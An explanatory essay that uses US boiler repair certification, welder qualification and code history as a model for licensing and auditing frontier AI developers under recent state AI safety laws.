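# Boiler repair stamps as a model for licensing AI developers: certifying the organisation and checking the individual work

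## Boiler codes, AI safety frameworks and three things one can certify

An R stamp is the mark that a repair company puts on a boiler or pressure vessel it has repaired. In most of the United States, only a company with an R Certificate may do this work. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief boiler inspectors of US states and cities and of Canadian provinces, issues the certificate for three years. To get it, a company must show auditors a working quality system, meaning the written procedures, responsibilities and records it uses to control its work. Each of its welders also passes a practical test, and an inspector from an outside agency accepts or rejects each repair.

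Since 2023, researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed licences or outside audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whoever designs such a scheme must decide whether to examine the company, its staff or the model, and what happens if the model changes after the examination. Boiler regulators settled both questions for boilers long ago, so their system is a useful, if imperfect, comparison.

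A boiler is a closed vessel that heats water, usually to make steam. A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a compressed-air tank or a chemical reactor, that holds gas or liquid at a pressure well above that of its surroundings. Much of a boiler's danger comes from its water, which stays liquid under pressure far above 100 °C. If the shell tears, the pressure drops, part of the water flashes into steam that takes up roughly 1,600 times as much space, and the vessel bursts. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress around the circumference is *pr/t*, where *p* is the pressure, *r* the radius and *t* the wall thickness, so a plate one third thinner carries 50% more stress. A plate can be thinned by years of corrosion or by a bad repair done in an afternoon.

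### The Sultana and the Steamboat Acts

In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana was at Vicksburg, Mississippi, with a leaking boiler. A replacement would have taken three or four days, and the captain was short of money. According to *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the hasty repair was a riveted patch thinner than the original wall. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, R.G. Taylor, who did the work, said the captain was in a hurry and did not want to take the time for the necessary repairs. The captain then took on as many as 2,300 soldiers, most of them released prisoners of war, although the boat's legal capacity was 376. On April 27, above Memphis, three of the four boilers exploded. The disaster killed more than 1,500 people according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and more than 1,700 by other counts.

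Most retellings overstate how certain it is that the patch sank the boat. According to one of the two ASME accounts, the leaky boiler gave way against a strong current. According to the other, nobody ever determined the cause. An official report from 1865, reproduced in *Today in History*, includes a secondhand account that an engineer, before dying of burns, described the boilers as sound and full of water. The repair was plainly bad and probably contributed to the explosion, but its role has not been proved.

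Federal boiler law was by then 27 years old. Congress passed the first Steamboat Act in 1838, after the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati and left about 150 people dead or missing. The Act required district judges to appoint inspectors who had no financial interest in building steamboats. It required the inspectors to make sure that hulls and boilers were safe, but did not define "safe". Judges struggled to find people who understood steamboats and had no financial stake in them. Carleton College's *Steamboat Technology* describes inspectors who were unqualified or even corrupt.

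The Act of 1852 was far more specific. It listed the permitted boiler materials, required a hydrostatic test (the inspector fills the boiler with water under pressure and looks for leaks) and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. The Act was in force when Taylor riveted his patch. In 1871 Congress gave the Steamboat Inspection Service a central office in Washington and set uniform qualifications for inspectors.

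### The ASME code and the National Board

The Steamboat Acts did not cover factory boilers. ASME counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, the year it was founded, and more than 2,000 over the next decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890. On March 10, 1905, a boiler explosion levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules soon afterwards. The federal government was reluctant to regulate industry, so engineers and trade groups wrote the national rules. Some manufacturers fought the rules. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler trade, accused ASME of underhand dealing and of trying to sabotage his company.

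ASME published its first Boiler Code, the 1914 edition, in 1915. That edition had 114 small pages, while the present code fills 28 books. ASME says that 49 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code by law. In 1919 the chief inspectors of several states and cities founded the National Board so that a boiler that passed inspection in one place would be accepted in another.

The National Board issues the R Certificate to repair companies, while ASME certifies manufacturers of new equipment. The National Board also commissions inspectors and publishes the National Board Inspection Code (NBIC), whose Part 3 governs repairs and alterations. People often call the R stamp an ASME stamp, an easy mistake because repair companies usually work on vessels that already carry ASME's mark and use welders who qualified under ASME's rules. Neither body can compel anyone to follow its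 rules. Only the jurisdiction can do that, meaning the state or city whose law adopts the codes and forbids uncertified companies to do the work.

### Certification, accreditation and licence

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that something meets a stated standard. In accreditation, an authority examines the certifier and attests that it is competent to certify. A licence is permission from a public authority to do something the law otherwise forbids. A company has to stop the licensed activity if it loses its licence, while losing a certificate may only lose it customers. The R Certificate is formally a certificate, but it works as a licence in jurisdictions that require it for boiler repairs. The trade uses these terms more loosely. ASME, for instance, writes of the manufacturers it has "accredited", where "certified" would be the stricter word.

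One can certify an organisation, a person or a piece of work, and each requires different evidence. To certify a repair company, auditors read its procedures, check its records and watch how it handles a job. They learn whether the company knows how to do sound work and has a way to catch unsound work. The resulting certificate is a forecast, which is valuable because it covers future jobs, but it cannot show what happened on any particular one.

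A test of a person is narrower. A welder makes a sample joint, and an examiner bends or X-rays it. The result shows skill at that kind of joint, but not how the welder will act when the boss is in a hurry. Taylor, by his own account, knew that the Sultana needed a better repair than the one he made, so a certificate of his skill would not have kept the boat in port for the extra days that repair required.

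Inspecting the work gives the most direct evidence. An inspector at Vicksburg with the power to hold the Sultana could have rejected the patch, no matter who had riveted it. But an inspector finds only the defects that the method can detect, and learns nothing about the company's next repair. Corrosion, a second repair or a higher pressure setting can also invalidate the finding, and the Sultana had another leak repaired at Memphis.

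### AI models and frontier AI frameworks

A developer trains an AI model by running it over very large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Nobody chooses the weights one by one, so developers discover much of what a model can do only by testing it. Safety evaluations test for dangerous abilities or conduct, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, breaking into a computer system or deceiving the people overseeing the model. The developer then releases the model, either as a service on its own computers or by publishing the weights for others to download.

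After releasing a model, developers train it further, rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to new tools and alter the filters around it. Any of these changes can affect how the model behaves, and on a hosted service they can reach every user at once. An evaluation therefore covers only the version tested, just as the inspection of a boiler repair covers only that repair.

The nearest thing in AI to a repair company's quality system is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. State laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A framework typically sets out thresholds of dangerous capability, the tests for them and the safeguards that apply when a model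 reaches them. But an AI developer sets most of its own thresholds, whereas a repair company's procedures must satisfy a code that other people wrote.

### From licensing to disclosure and audit

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency to license AI work above some level of capability. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that industry self-regulation was a first step and that governments would have to do more. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and enforcement, with licensing as one option. Their suggested standards included risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny of the model and continued monitoring afterwards.

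Legislators adopted reporting requirements but not licensing. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed duties on developers, computing providers and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Drafts of the later California and New York laws both required outside assessment, but legislators removed the requirement.

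Three states now have similar AI safety laws, whose main duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires these developers to publish a frontier AI framework, post a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents; outside assessment is optional (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties. Its final text requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and bars them from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but does not require an outside audit (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)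 Act*). Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first of the three laws to require developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That duty begins in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of this is a licence like those for boiler work. New York comes closest, because a large developer may not operate there without a current statement. But the statement is a registration that lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official judges the developer's competence before accepting it.

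The Illinois audit resembles organisational certification more closely. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the one Pritzker signed, bars auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* describes the bill as checking whether developers are complying with their own policies, so a developer with lax policies could pass.

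Developers also largely decide which later changes to a model require a new report. The New York law and the Illinois bill both require a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is large enough to qualify.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating the large businesses that develop frontier models, arguing that criteria tied to the models, such as the computing power used in training, may soon go out of date. That is a good reason to use characteristics of the company to decide when regulation applies, but a weaker reason to leave individual models unexamined.

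### Lindsey's lessons from the Steamboat Acts

In July 2026, Lindsey used the Steamboat Acts to criticise SB 1047. Lindsey argues that the 1838 Act failed because it didn't define "safe", and that the 1852 Act supplied the detail but lacked central enforcement. In Lindsey's view, Congress got it right in 1871 with an expert national body that could regulate how steamboats were used as well as how they were built. Lindsey argues that SB 1047 repeated the error of 1838 by leaving crucial technical detail to an agency and a board, and concludes that AI law needs precise rules, central oversight and some control over how people use the technology.

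The point about vagueness is well founded, and it applies even more to the laws that passed, which let developers set the thresholds. But the 1852 Act could be detailed because engineers already knew which materials held and had a test that loaded a boiler much as service would. No AI evaluation is yet as clearly related to safety in use.

Lindsey's other main transport example supports the same conclusion. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 set precise speed limits of four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the Act for heavy traction engines but kept the speed limit until 1896, when inventors were already building light motor cars. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly defends compulsory transparency as the starting point for AI because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Detailed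 rules seem to work best once engineers know what to measure.

The case for a central agency is weaker still. Factory boilers came under largely uniform rules without a national regulator, through a private code, state laws and a board of state and city inspectors. Major reform was also still needed after the 1871 Act, although Lindsey suggests otherwise. In June 1904, some weeks after federal inspectors had passed it, the steamboat General Slocum burned in New York's East River. About a thousand people died, many of them wearing rotted life preservers.

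## The R Certificate: how a boiler repair company is authorised

A company that wants to repair boilers must meet the requirements in two National Board documents. NB-415 sets the conditions for getting and keeping an R Certificate, and Part 3 of the NBIC sets the technical rules for the work. The National Board (2026) also publishes a guide with ASME for the teams that review companies. The guide's checklists show what an applicant must prove in practice.

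### The application and the inspection agency

To be authorised, according to the National Board's *R Certificate of Authorization*, a company needs a written quality system, the current NBIC, the construction code for the equipment it will work on, and a contract with an Authorized Inspection Agency, whose inspectors hold National Board commissions. It sends the first page of that contract with its application, so a company that no agency will take on never reaches a review.

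The agency looks at finished repairs, but its inspector must also accept the company's quality manual, and every later revision, before the company uses it. The inspector also sits on the team that reviews the company, often with a supervisor from the same agency.

The repair company pays the inspector's agency and can switch to another, so an inspector who keeps rejecting work may lose the agency a client. The National Board has some safeguards. It issues the inspector's commission itself, the agency's supervisor audits each inspector's performance, and the leader of a company's review should report an inspector who is not following the Board's rules. But the supervisor works for the same agency, and the review leader normally comes once every three years.

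The Illinois Administrative Code allows a better arrangement, in which the agency already responsible for the boiler accepts the repair. That agency is often the boiler's insurer, which would have to pay if the boiler exploded. But the code also lets the repair company's own agency accept the work instead.

The new Illinois AI law has the same weakness, since each developer hires its own auditor. The law bans shared financial interests and payment that depends on the audit's result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year.

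### What the quality manual must cover

The quality manual sets out who does each task, when and how they do it, and what record they keep. Someone in upper management signs a statement of authority at the front. The statement must give the people responsible for quality the freedom to identify problems and propose solutions, and commit management to supporting them.

The National Board (2025) lists 27 headings on its review form, NB-202, that reviewers check twice, once in the manual and once in the shop. The table groups these headings and gives each group a typical question based on the reviewers' guide. Non-destructive examination means looking for flaws without damaging the metal, for instance with X-rays or ultrasound. A nonconformity is anything that violates the NBIC, the construction code, the law or the company's own manual.

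| Group | Headings on the form | A question reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Authorisations; title page; contents page; scope of work; statement of authority and responsibility; manual control; organisation | Who may revise the manual, and does the inspector accept revisions first? |
| Planning | Construction code; drawings, design and specifications; repair methods; alteration methods; materials; method of performing work; multiple locations; field controls | How does the company identify the metal already in the boiler? |
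| Processes | Welding; non-destructive examination; heat treatment | How does the person assigning welders know that their qualifications are current? |
| Checking | Examination and tests; calibration; inspections; acceptance and inspection of the repair or alteration; correction of nonconformities | Who may release an item after someone has found a fault in it? |
| Stamping and records | Control of the R stamp; report form; exhibits; records retention | Who keeps the stamp, and who certifies the report? |

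A company need not do everything on the list. If it never heat-treats metal, for example, it must state this explicitly in its manual and cannot also include controls for heat treatment. Otherwise, someone could later claim to have followed a procedure that the company had never put into use.

Reviewers sometimes find that a shop works differently from its manual. The National Board then has the company rewrite the manual to match what the shop does. The new text must still meet the NBIC, so the company cannot use the rewrite to lower the standard. By contrast, a frontier developer whose auditor found that it had departed from its framework could, in principle, relax the framework to match what it does.

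### The review

The state's boiler authority or a representative of the National Board leads the review. If the company also wants an ASME certificate to build new equipment, one team can examine it for both.

In Texas, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Joint Reviews*, a state official leads the team, and the other two members are the inspector and supervisor from the applicant's own inspection agency. The supervisor does not have to attend if the company is new or has done no code work since its last review.

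The Texas team spends two to six hours on the first afternoon checking whether the manual covers every requirement, usually away from the company's premises. At eight the next morning, the team meets the managers and then watches the system at work. Reviewers interview the people with duties under the manual, including engineers, quality staff, the welding supervisor, welders and whoever receives materials. A welder must also weld on a demonstration item during the visit.

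If the company has code work in progress, the demonstration must include it. If it has none, it can demonstrate on a mock-up, provided that the mock-up is representative and that staff document the work throughout as they would a real job. New applicants will often have to do this, because they cannot yet legally repair boilers in states that require the certificate.

A certificate holder with no current work can also use a mock-up at renewal. The review form has a box for whether the company has used its certificate in the past three years, so some companies evidently come up for renewal without having used it. A company could apparently keep its certificate for years on mock-ups alone. Reviewers also pull files from recent jobs at busier companies. When they find a deficiency in an active shop, the team leader has to judge whether it is isolated or systemic and estimate how many finished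 items it affects.

The team then meets in private and recommends issuing the certificate, issuing it with a follow-up within 30 days, or reviewing the company again. The company's own inspection agency carries out the follow-up. A team member from the agency can file a minority report if they disagree, and the company can appeal. The National Board makes the final decision. Team members may not discuss the findings with outsiders unless the company and its agency agree, so a customer can learn that a company passed but not how close it came to failing.

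### The certificate and its limits

The National Board charges $1,150 for a three-year certificate and a one-time fee of $150 for the loan of the steel stamp. Texas charges $1,700 for the review. A new company in Texas therefore pays $3,000 in fees, plus the cost of its inspection agency, and should allow three to six months for the process.

The certificate carries the company's name, address and scope. The scope covers the type of work (repairs, alterations or both), where the company may do it (in its own shop, at the customer's site or both) and the materials it may work on (metal, graphite or reinforced plastic). A "design only" scope is for companies that do the calculations for an alteration and leave the welding to others.

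A certified company that changes its name, location or scope must apply for a revision and show that its inspection agency has accepted the revised manual. The Board tells the state about a change of location, and the company may need another review at the new site.

When a repair company changes owners, the new owners can keep its certificate only if they take full responsibility for everything the company has done under it. Otherwise they must apply as a new company, with a new number.

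The company marks its work with a stamp that it has only on loan, and its manual must name the person who has custody of the stamp. The Board can also send people between renewals, and the attendance sheet attached to its review form has boxes for an audit and an investigation as well as a review.

### One repair, from the call to the stamp

Suppose the shell of a factory's steam boiler has corroded, and the owner calls a repair company. The company first checks that its certificate covers the job, since a company certified only for work in its own shop may not weld in the customer's boiler room. Some states involve an inspector even earlier. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Repairs and alterations* requires the owner to notify an inspector before any repair and get the inspector's advice on its method and extent.

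The company's staff then plan the work. They identify the existing steel and choose the new plate, the examinations, any heat treatment and a welding procedure. A welding procedure is a written recipe for a particular kind of weld, and the company must already have proved it on test pieces. The staff list the steps on a traveler, a checklist that accompanies the job. People sign and date each step as they finish it.

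Work may not start until the inspector has accepted the job. The inspector also marks hold points on the traveler, which are stages where the welders must stop until the inspector has looked at the work. On this boiler, a sensible hold point would be just after the crew has cut out the corroded metal, when the inspector can see from the edges of the hole whether the new plate will join sound steel. If these rules had applied at Vicksburg, the Sultana's captain would have had to persuade an inspector as well as Taylor.

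Next, a supervisor assigns a welder whose practical test covers this kind of joint, and the welder marks the finished weld or signs for it on a map of the job. The inspector can require a new test of any welder or procedure, and has the right to see every drawing, calculation and test result. If an examination reveals a flaw, the company decides how to correct it, but the inspector must agree to the correction before anyone welds again, and can add hold points.

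The company carries out a final pressure test if the job needs one, and in Illinois the inspector may require it. The company then completes and certifies Form R-1, the report of repair, and presents it to the inspector. The inspector certifies on the National Board's *Form R-1* (2021) that "to the best of my knowledge and belief" the work complies with the NBIC. The same paragraph disclaims any warranty, and any liability of the inspector or the agency for injury or damage. The signature is therefore evidence that a qualified outsider examined the work, but it doesn't guarantee the work.

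The company also stamps the boiler's nameplate with the R symbol. According to the National Board's *Accreditation*, the stamp means that a commissioned inspector verified that the repair met the requirements. So although the company holds the certificate, each stamp applies to a single repair, and the company cannot vouch for that repair without an inspector. An inspector can still fail, as one did before the Loy-Lange explosion in St. Louis.

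Minor jobs can follow a shorter procedure. A company may include a programme of "routine repairs" in its manual if the state accepts the programme, and it then marks these jobs as routine on the R-1. In Illinois, the inspector decides whether a routine repair needs the standard form.

According to minutes from the National Board (2026), the repair inspector's duties end with the paperwork, and later checks belong to the agency that inspects the boiler in service. This was the stated reason for a change that an NBIC subgroup considered in January 2026 to the rules on inspecting certain steels after a weld repair. The repair inspector may work for a different agency, so the record has to pass between the two. The National Board therefore strongly recommends registering each repair form with it if the vessel itself is registered there, which builds up a history of all the work on that vessel.

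### When a repair becomes an alteration

A repair restores a boiler to a sound condition under its existing design, while an alteration changes the design or the boiler's ability to hold pressure. Running the same factory's boiler at a 10% higher pressure would be an alteration even if nobody touched the metal. The stress in the shell would also rise by 10%, and someone would have to show that the old plate can bear it.

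A company that wants its certificate to cover alterations must submit a design package to the review team. Alterations are reported on Form R-2, where the certificate holder that did the design is named separately and signs for that part, according to the National Board's *Guide for Completing Form R-2, Report of Alteration, NB-229*. One company can therefore take responsibility for the calculations and another for the welding.

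Some changes are hard to classify as repairs or alterations. Heat treatment after welding relieves stresses in the metal without changing the vessel's shape or thickness. Yet an earlier ruling held that applying it for the first time is an alteration, according to National Board committee papers about a user in Texas who wanted to heat-treat an existing vessel for a new service. National Board papers also show that in July 2023 the same subgroup had before it a proposal to clarify the definitions of "repair" and "alteration" and revise the examples of each.

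Steel vessels are much simpler than AI models, but their engineers still need rulings on what counts as a significant change. Frontier developers largely decide that question for themselves, whereas a repair company must have an inspector accept the job before it starts. Doubtful cases can go to the code committee.

### How state law gives the certificate force

The Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 296-104-503* (2020) allows only organisations with a valid R Certificate to repair or alter ordinary boilers and pressure vessels. A company must file a controlled copy of its quality manual with the state before it starts mechanical work there. Within 45 days of finishing each job, it must send in form R-1 or R-2, together with the traveler signed by its own quality staff and the inspector. State officials can then check the steps of a repair against the procedures the company promised to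 follow. The state's chief inspector must authorise work on nonstandard boilers and vessels.

Texas officials are more involved in certification because they lead the reviews. The state also issues its own certificates to companies that repair only the boilers they own. But in the papers on the heat-treatment case, the state's chief inspector reported that Texas law does not address pressure vessels. A customer or an insurer may require a Texas company that repairs a compressed-air tank to have an R Certificate, but the state apparently does not.

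Federal inspectors have relied on the system too. In *NVIC 11-92*, the U.S. Coast Guard, which took over the work of the Steamboat Inspection Service, planned to adopt the NBIC for repairs to the boilers it inspects. Its officers would still review plans and inspect the work themselves when an owner asked or when they thought it necessary.

### Who writes the codes: ASME v. Hydrolevel

These laws make private committees' rules legally binding. ASME's volunteers come from all parts of the pressure equipment industry. The NBIC's main committee also consists of industry experts, according to GlobalSpec's *National Board Inspection Code (NBIC)*, and it issues a new edition every two years after a public review. These experts know how boilers fail, but many of them work for companies that gain or lose depending on what the code allows.

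In 1971 McDonnell and Miller, a Chicago company, dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs, which turn off a heating boiler's burner before the boiler runs dry. A rival, Hydrolevel, had just won an important customer in Brooklyn with an electronic cutoff. Some of its models had a short delay so that ordinary turbulence in the water would not repeatedly switch the burner off and on.

According to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, McDonnell and Miller's vice president for sales, Eugene Mitchell, hoped to protect his market by getting ASME to declare that a delay in the fuel cutoff broke its code. The relevant clause required a cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, but it did not mention delays. Mitchell's colleague John James sat on the ASME subcommittee for heating boilers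 and had played a leading part in writing the clause.

The two men had dinner in Chicago with the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, who was also a vice president of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Hardin agreed with their reading. James then drafted an inquiry to ASME, and Hardin suggested changes. ASME's staff passed the inquiry to Hardin to answer, because he chaired the relevant subcommittee. He could answer without consulting the other members because his reply counted as an "unofficial communication". He wrote that a cutoff must operate immediately, and McDonnell and Miller's salesmen used his reply to argue against Hydrolevel's product.

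Hydrolevel found out in 1972 through a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee. He stayed out of its discussion but helped draft the reply, which upheld part of Hardin's interpretation. Hydrolevel never sold enough cutoffs to survive and eventually went bankrupt.

In 1975 Hydrolevel sued both companies and ASME for conspiring to restrain trade. McDonnell and Miller settled for $750,000 and Hartford for $75,000. ASME contested the suit, arguing that it had gained nothing and should not have to pay for volunteers who had acted on their own behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three in *American Soc. of M. E.'s v. Hydrolevel Corp.* on May 17, 1982. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, called ASME "in reality an extra-governmental agency" whose reputation gave its subcommittee officials the power to frustrate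 competition. After a second trial over damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million.

ASME then required at least five people, instead of two, to review an interpretation before release. It began to publish its answers, which had previously stayed between the inquirer and the committee, and to tell recipients that they could appeal. Staff and volunteers had to sign a pledge to follow rules on conflicts of interest. Every two years, each committee had to review whether its work had served the public interest.

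The victim was a competitor. Nobody showed that the code had made boilers less safe, and Hardin's reading was, if anything, the stricter one. Still, a committee that can interpret a rule to keep out a rival could also interpret one to spare its members an expense. ASME's reforms make it much harder for one or two people to do either in private. They protect less well against an interest that the whole industry shares, because the reviewers come from that industry too. This problem would be worse in a code for frontier AI, where a handful of competing companies employ many of the people who know the most capable models best.

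## Welder qualification: how an individual is tested and marks the work

Before the repair company could assign a welder to the factory's boiler, the company had to show that its welding procedure produces a strong enough joint, and the welder had to make a test joint without serious flaws. Both tests follow Section IX, the part of ASME's code that covers welding.

Companies run both tests in advance because a finished weld is hard to judge. The nuclear industry calls this kind of work a "special process". EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, defines the term in *Guidelines for Using a Single Weld Qualification Code in Nuclear Power Plant* (2013) as a process whose result depends heavily on skill or close control and whose quality is hard to determine by inspecting the product. Training an AI model fits that definition rather well.

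### One test for the procedure, another for the welder

The tests involve three documents. The welding procedure specification gives the welder written instructions covering the metals, the electrodes, any preheating and the electrical settings. In 2015 ASME reworded its sample form for this document so that companies "specify" settings instead of "recording" them, according to a summary attached to the Minnesota Board of High Pressure Piping Systems' *Special Meeting Minutes* (2017). The procedure qualification record is the evidence that the procedure works, and gives the conditions under which someone welded a test piece and the results of the tests on it. The welder's qualification record gives the conditions and results of one person's test and the range of work that the person may then do.

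To test a procedure, a laboratory pulls some strips of the welded metal until they break and bends others. The strips must be at least as strong and ductile as the code requires for that metal, and some jobs also need a test of toughness. ASME does not require an X-ray for the procedure test, according to TWI's *ASME IX NDT tests for welding procedure qualifications*. The welder's test checks for flaws, such as cracks, trapped slag or places where the new metal has not fused with the old. A skilled welder who follows a bad procedure can make a joint that has no such flaws but is too brittle to use.

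For decades, ASME itself confused testing a welder with testing a procedure. The short-circuiting mode of gas-shielded welding often leaves unfused metal, and the risk grows with thickness. ASME therefore limited welds to 1.1 times the thickness of the test piece, and applied this limit to procedures as well as welders. *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2021 Edition* (Sperko, 2021) says the committee "belatedly recognized" that the limit concerned flaws, not strength. The committee dropped the limit for procedures and kept it for welders.

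### A test on six-inch pipe

Suppose the company tests a new welder on a carbon steel pipe with an outside diameter of 6.625 inches and a wall 0.432 inches thick. The pipe is fixed at 45 degrees, so the welder must move around it and weld in the flat, vertical and overhead positions to complete a single joint. The welder lays the first 0.100 inches of metal with E6010 electrodes and the remaining 0.332 inches with E7018 electrodes.

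A supervisor watches the welder take the test. The form in Sperko's *ASME Section IX now requires those who test welders to be qualified* (2019) has spaces to record the identity document the supervisor checked, the current and voltage of each pass, and whether the test piece carries the welder's mark. The supervisor signs a statement that he or she filled it in while the welder was welding.

The company can then bend the joint or X-ray it. For the bend test, someone cuts four strips across the weld and bends each into a U around a rounded block. If a strip has thickness *t* and the block has radius *R*, the outer face stretches by *t*/(2*R* + *t*). A 3/8-inch-thick strip stretches by 20% on the standard block, which has a 3/4-inch radius. Sperko points out that testers can also bend this pipe's full 0.432-inch wall on the same block. This saves some grinding but raises the stretch to 22%.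 A strip passes if the stretched face has no open flaw longer than 1/8 inch (3 mm).

If the company chooses X-rays, it must examine at least 150 mm of weld. On a pipe, it must examine the whole circumference, about 530 mm here. The welder fails if the X-ray shows any crack or unfused area. Because an X-ray leaves the joint intact, the company can skip the test piece and examine the first 150 mm that the welder lays on a real job, according to *Welder Performance Qualification As Per ASME Section IX*. This saves time, but it means that someone who has not yet passed a test is working on real equipment.

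A welder who passes on this pipe may do the following work:

| Condition in the test | Work the welder may then do |
|---|---|
| Stick welding (an arc from a coated electrode) | Stick welding only |
| Pipe fixed at 45 degrees | Any position |
| Outside diameter of 6.625 inches | Pipe of 2.875 inches and larger |
| 0.332 inches of metal from E7018 | Up to 0.664 inches from E7018 |
| Carbon steel | Most steels and nickel alloys |

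The thickness limit comes from an ASME (2012) ruling on this exact wall and these two electrodes. The welder may deposit up to twice as much E7018 as in the test. For E6010 the limit is 0.864 inches, twice the whole wall, apparently because the E7018 deposited in the test also counts towards E6010 under the code. But the welder may not add the two limits together to fill a groove 1.528 inches deep.

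These limits do not apply to a welder who deposits at least 13 mm (about half an inch) of weld metal in at least three passes in the test. That welder may weld any thickness. The committee evidently decided that someone who can build up that much sound metal can also make thicker welds.

### Essential variables

An essential variable is a condition that the company cannot change beyond set limits without a new test. For a procedure, these conditions affect the strength and other mechanical properties of the joint, and for a person, they affect the ability to make a sound joint. If a change involves only a nonessential variable, the company can edit the procedure without a new test.

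The two lists differ a good deal. The company needs a new procedure test if it moves from carbon steel to stainless, because the metals behave differently, but the welder does not need a new test of skill. The welder's test covers a wide range of metals, which now includes a cobalt-based alloy, according to *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2025 Edition* (Sperko, 2025). By contrast, a welder who has tested only on flat plate is not allowed to weld overhead, because molten metal tends to fall out of an overhead joint, although the same procedure can usually be used for both positions.

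Backing, the material behind a joint that supports the molten metal, is another essential variable for welders. A welder who passed the test without backing may weld with or without it, but one who passed with backing may weld only with it.

The lists are sometimes wrong. From the early 1970s, ASME required a new procedure test for some jobs when the technique changed to welding vertically upwards, because it thought the change could reduce toughness. It deleted the rule in 2019. Sperko's *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2019 Edition* (2019) reports that the committee knew by then that upward welds made with a wide side-to-side motion can be surprisingly tough, and that a test made that way could be used to justify a different technique with worse results.

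A company can check ASME's list of changes that require a new test before making one, but frontier AI developers have no such list. One could be written for AI, covering changes such as further training or access to new tools. But ASME could draw on decades of experiments with steel when it set its limits, and it still had to correct them.

### The six-month rule

A welder's qualification lasts six months from the day of the test weld, unless the welder uses the same welding process again within that time, and each use starts another six months. A welding procedure does not expire, so companies may still use procedures that they tested under the 1962 code, provided that these meet the current rules for the equipment itself.

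The rule is easy to satisfy because one weld with a process maintains all of the welder's qualifications for that process. A welder could keep the right to weld pipe overhead by making simple joints on a bench, and nobody has to examine those joints. *Welder Performance Qualification & Certification* (2008), from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), lets a supervisor prove continued use with a requisition for welding materials, which is evidence that the welder drew electrodes from the store but not that the welds were good.

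The federal rule for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids is stricter. eCFR's *§ 195.222 Welders and welding operators* requires a welder to have used the process in the past six months and to have had one weld tested and found acceptable. The international standard ISO 9606 requires revalidation every two years, and TWI (2023) reports that European inspection bodies increasingly accept welders with ASME qualifications if they have been through a similar revalidation. ASME's rule guards against loss of skill through lack of practice, but a welder who works regularly with poor technique can keep a qualification indefinitely.

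The six-month limit also looks more like a convention than a measurement of how fast skill fades. According to *COVID-19 Update* (2020) from NCPWB, a bureau of pipe-welding contractors, ASME gave welders three extra months when the pandemic put them out of work in 2020, and the American Welding Society, which has a similar rule, gave them six. A welder whose qualification has lapsed can renew it with one successful test joint. Under the Los Alamos procedure, that joint restores the welder's qualification for every thickness, position and material previously qualified with that welding process.

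Section IX also requires the company to revoke a welder's qualifications for a type of work if there is "a specific reason to question" the welder's ability to do it. The welder's other qualifications remain valid. The clause that EPRI quotes does not specify how many bad welds should lead to revocation, so much depends on whether the employer wants to act. The outside inspector can also demand a new test, which matters most when the employer is short of welders.

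### The welder's mark

Each welder has a number, letter or symbol that no one else at the company uses. At Los Alamos it is the employee number. Welders normally put it on the metal about two inches from the weld. If several people work on one joint, each adds their own below the last.

Suppose an X-ray of the factory's boiler later shows unfused metal in the new seam. The mark identifies the welder, and the company can use its job records to find other joints with the same mark and examine those first. If those joints have the same flaw, the welder probably needs retraining or a new test. If the flaw also appears in other people's welds under the same procedure, the company should review the procedure closely. Without marks or records, it would have to examine everyone's welds or guess which ones to check.

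A hard stamp can damage the metal, because a sharp dent in highly stressed metal can start a crack. The U.S. Coast Guard requires the welder's symbol on certain ship's piping but forbids stamping it with dies where the pressure exceeds 600 pounds per square inch or the temperature exceeds 750 °F, according to eCFR's *§ 56.70-20 Qualification, general*. Los Alamos allows engraving tools as well as low-stress stamps.

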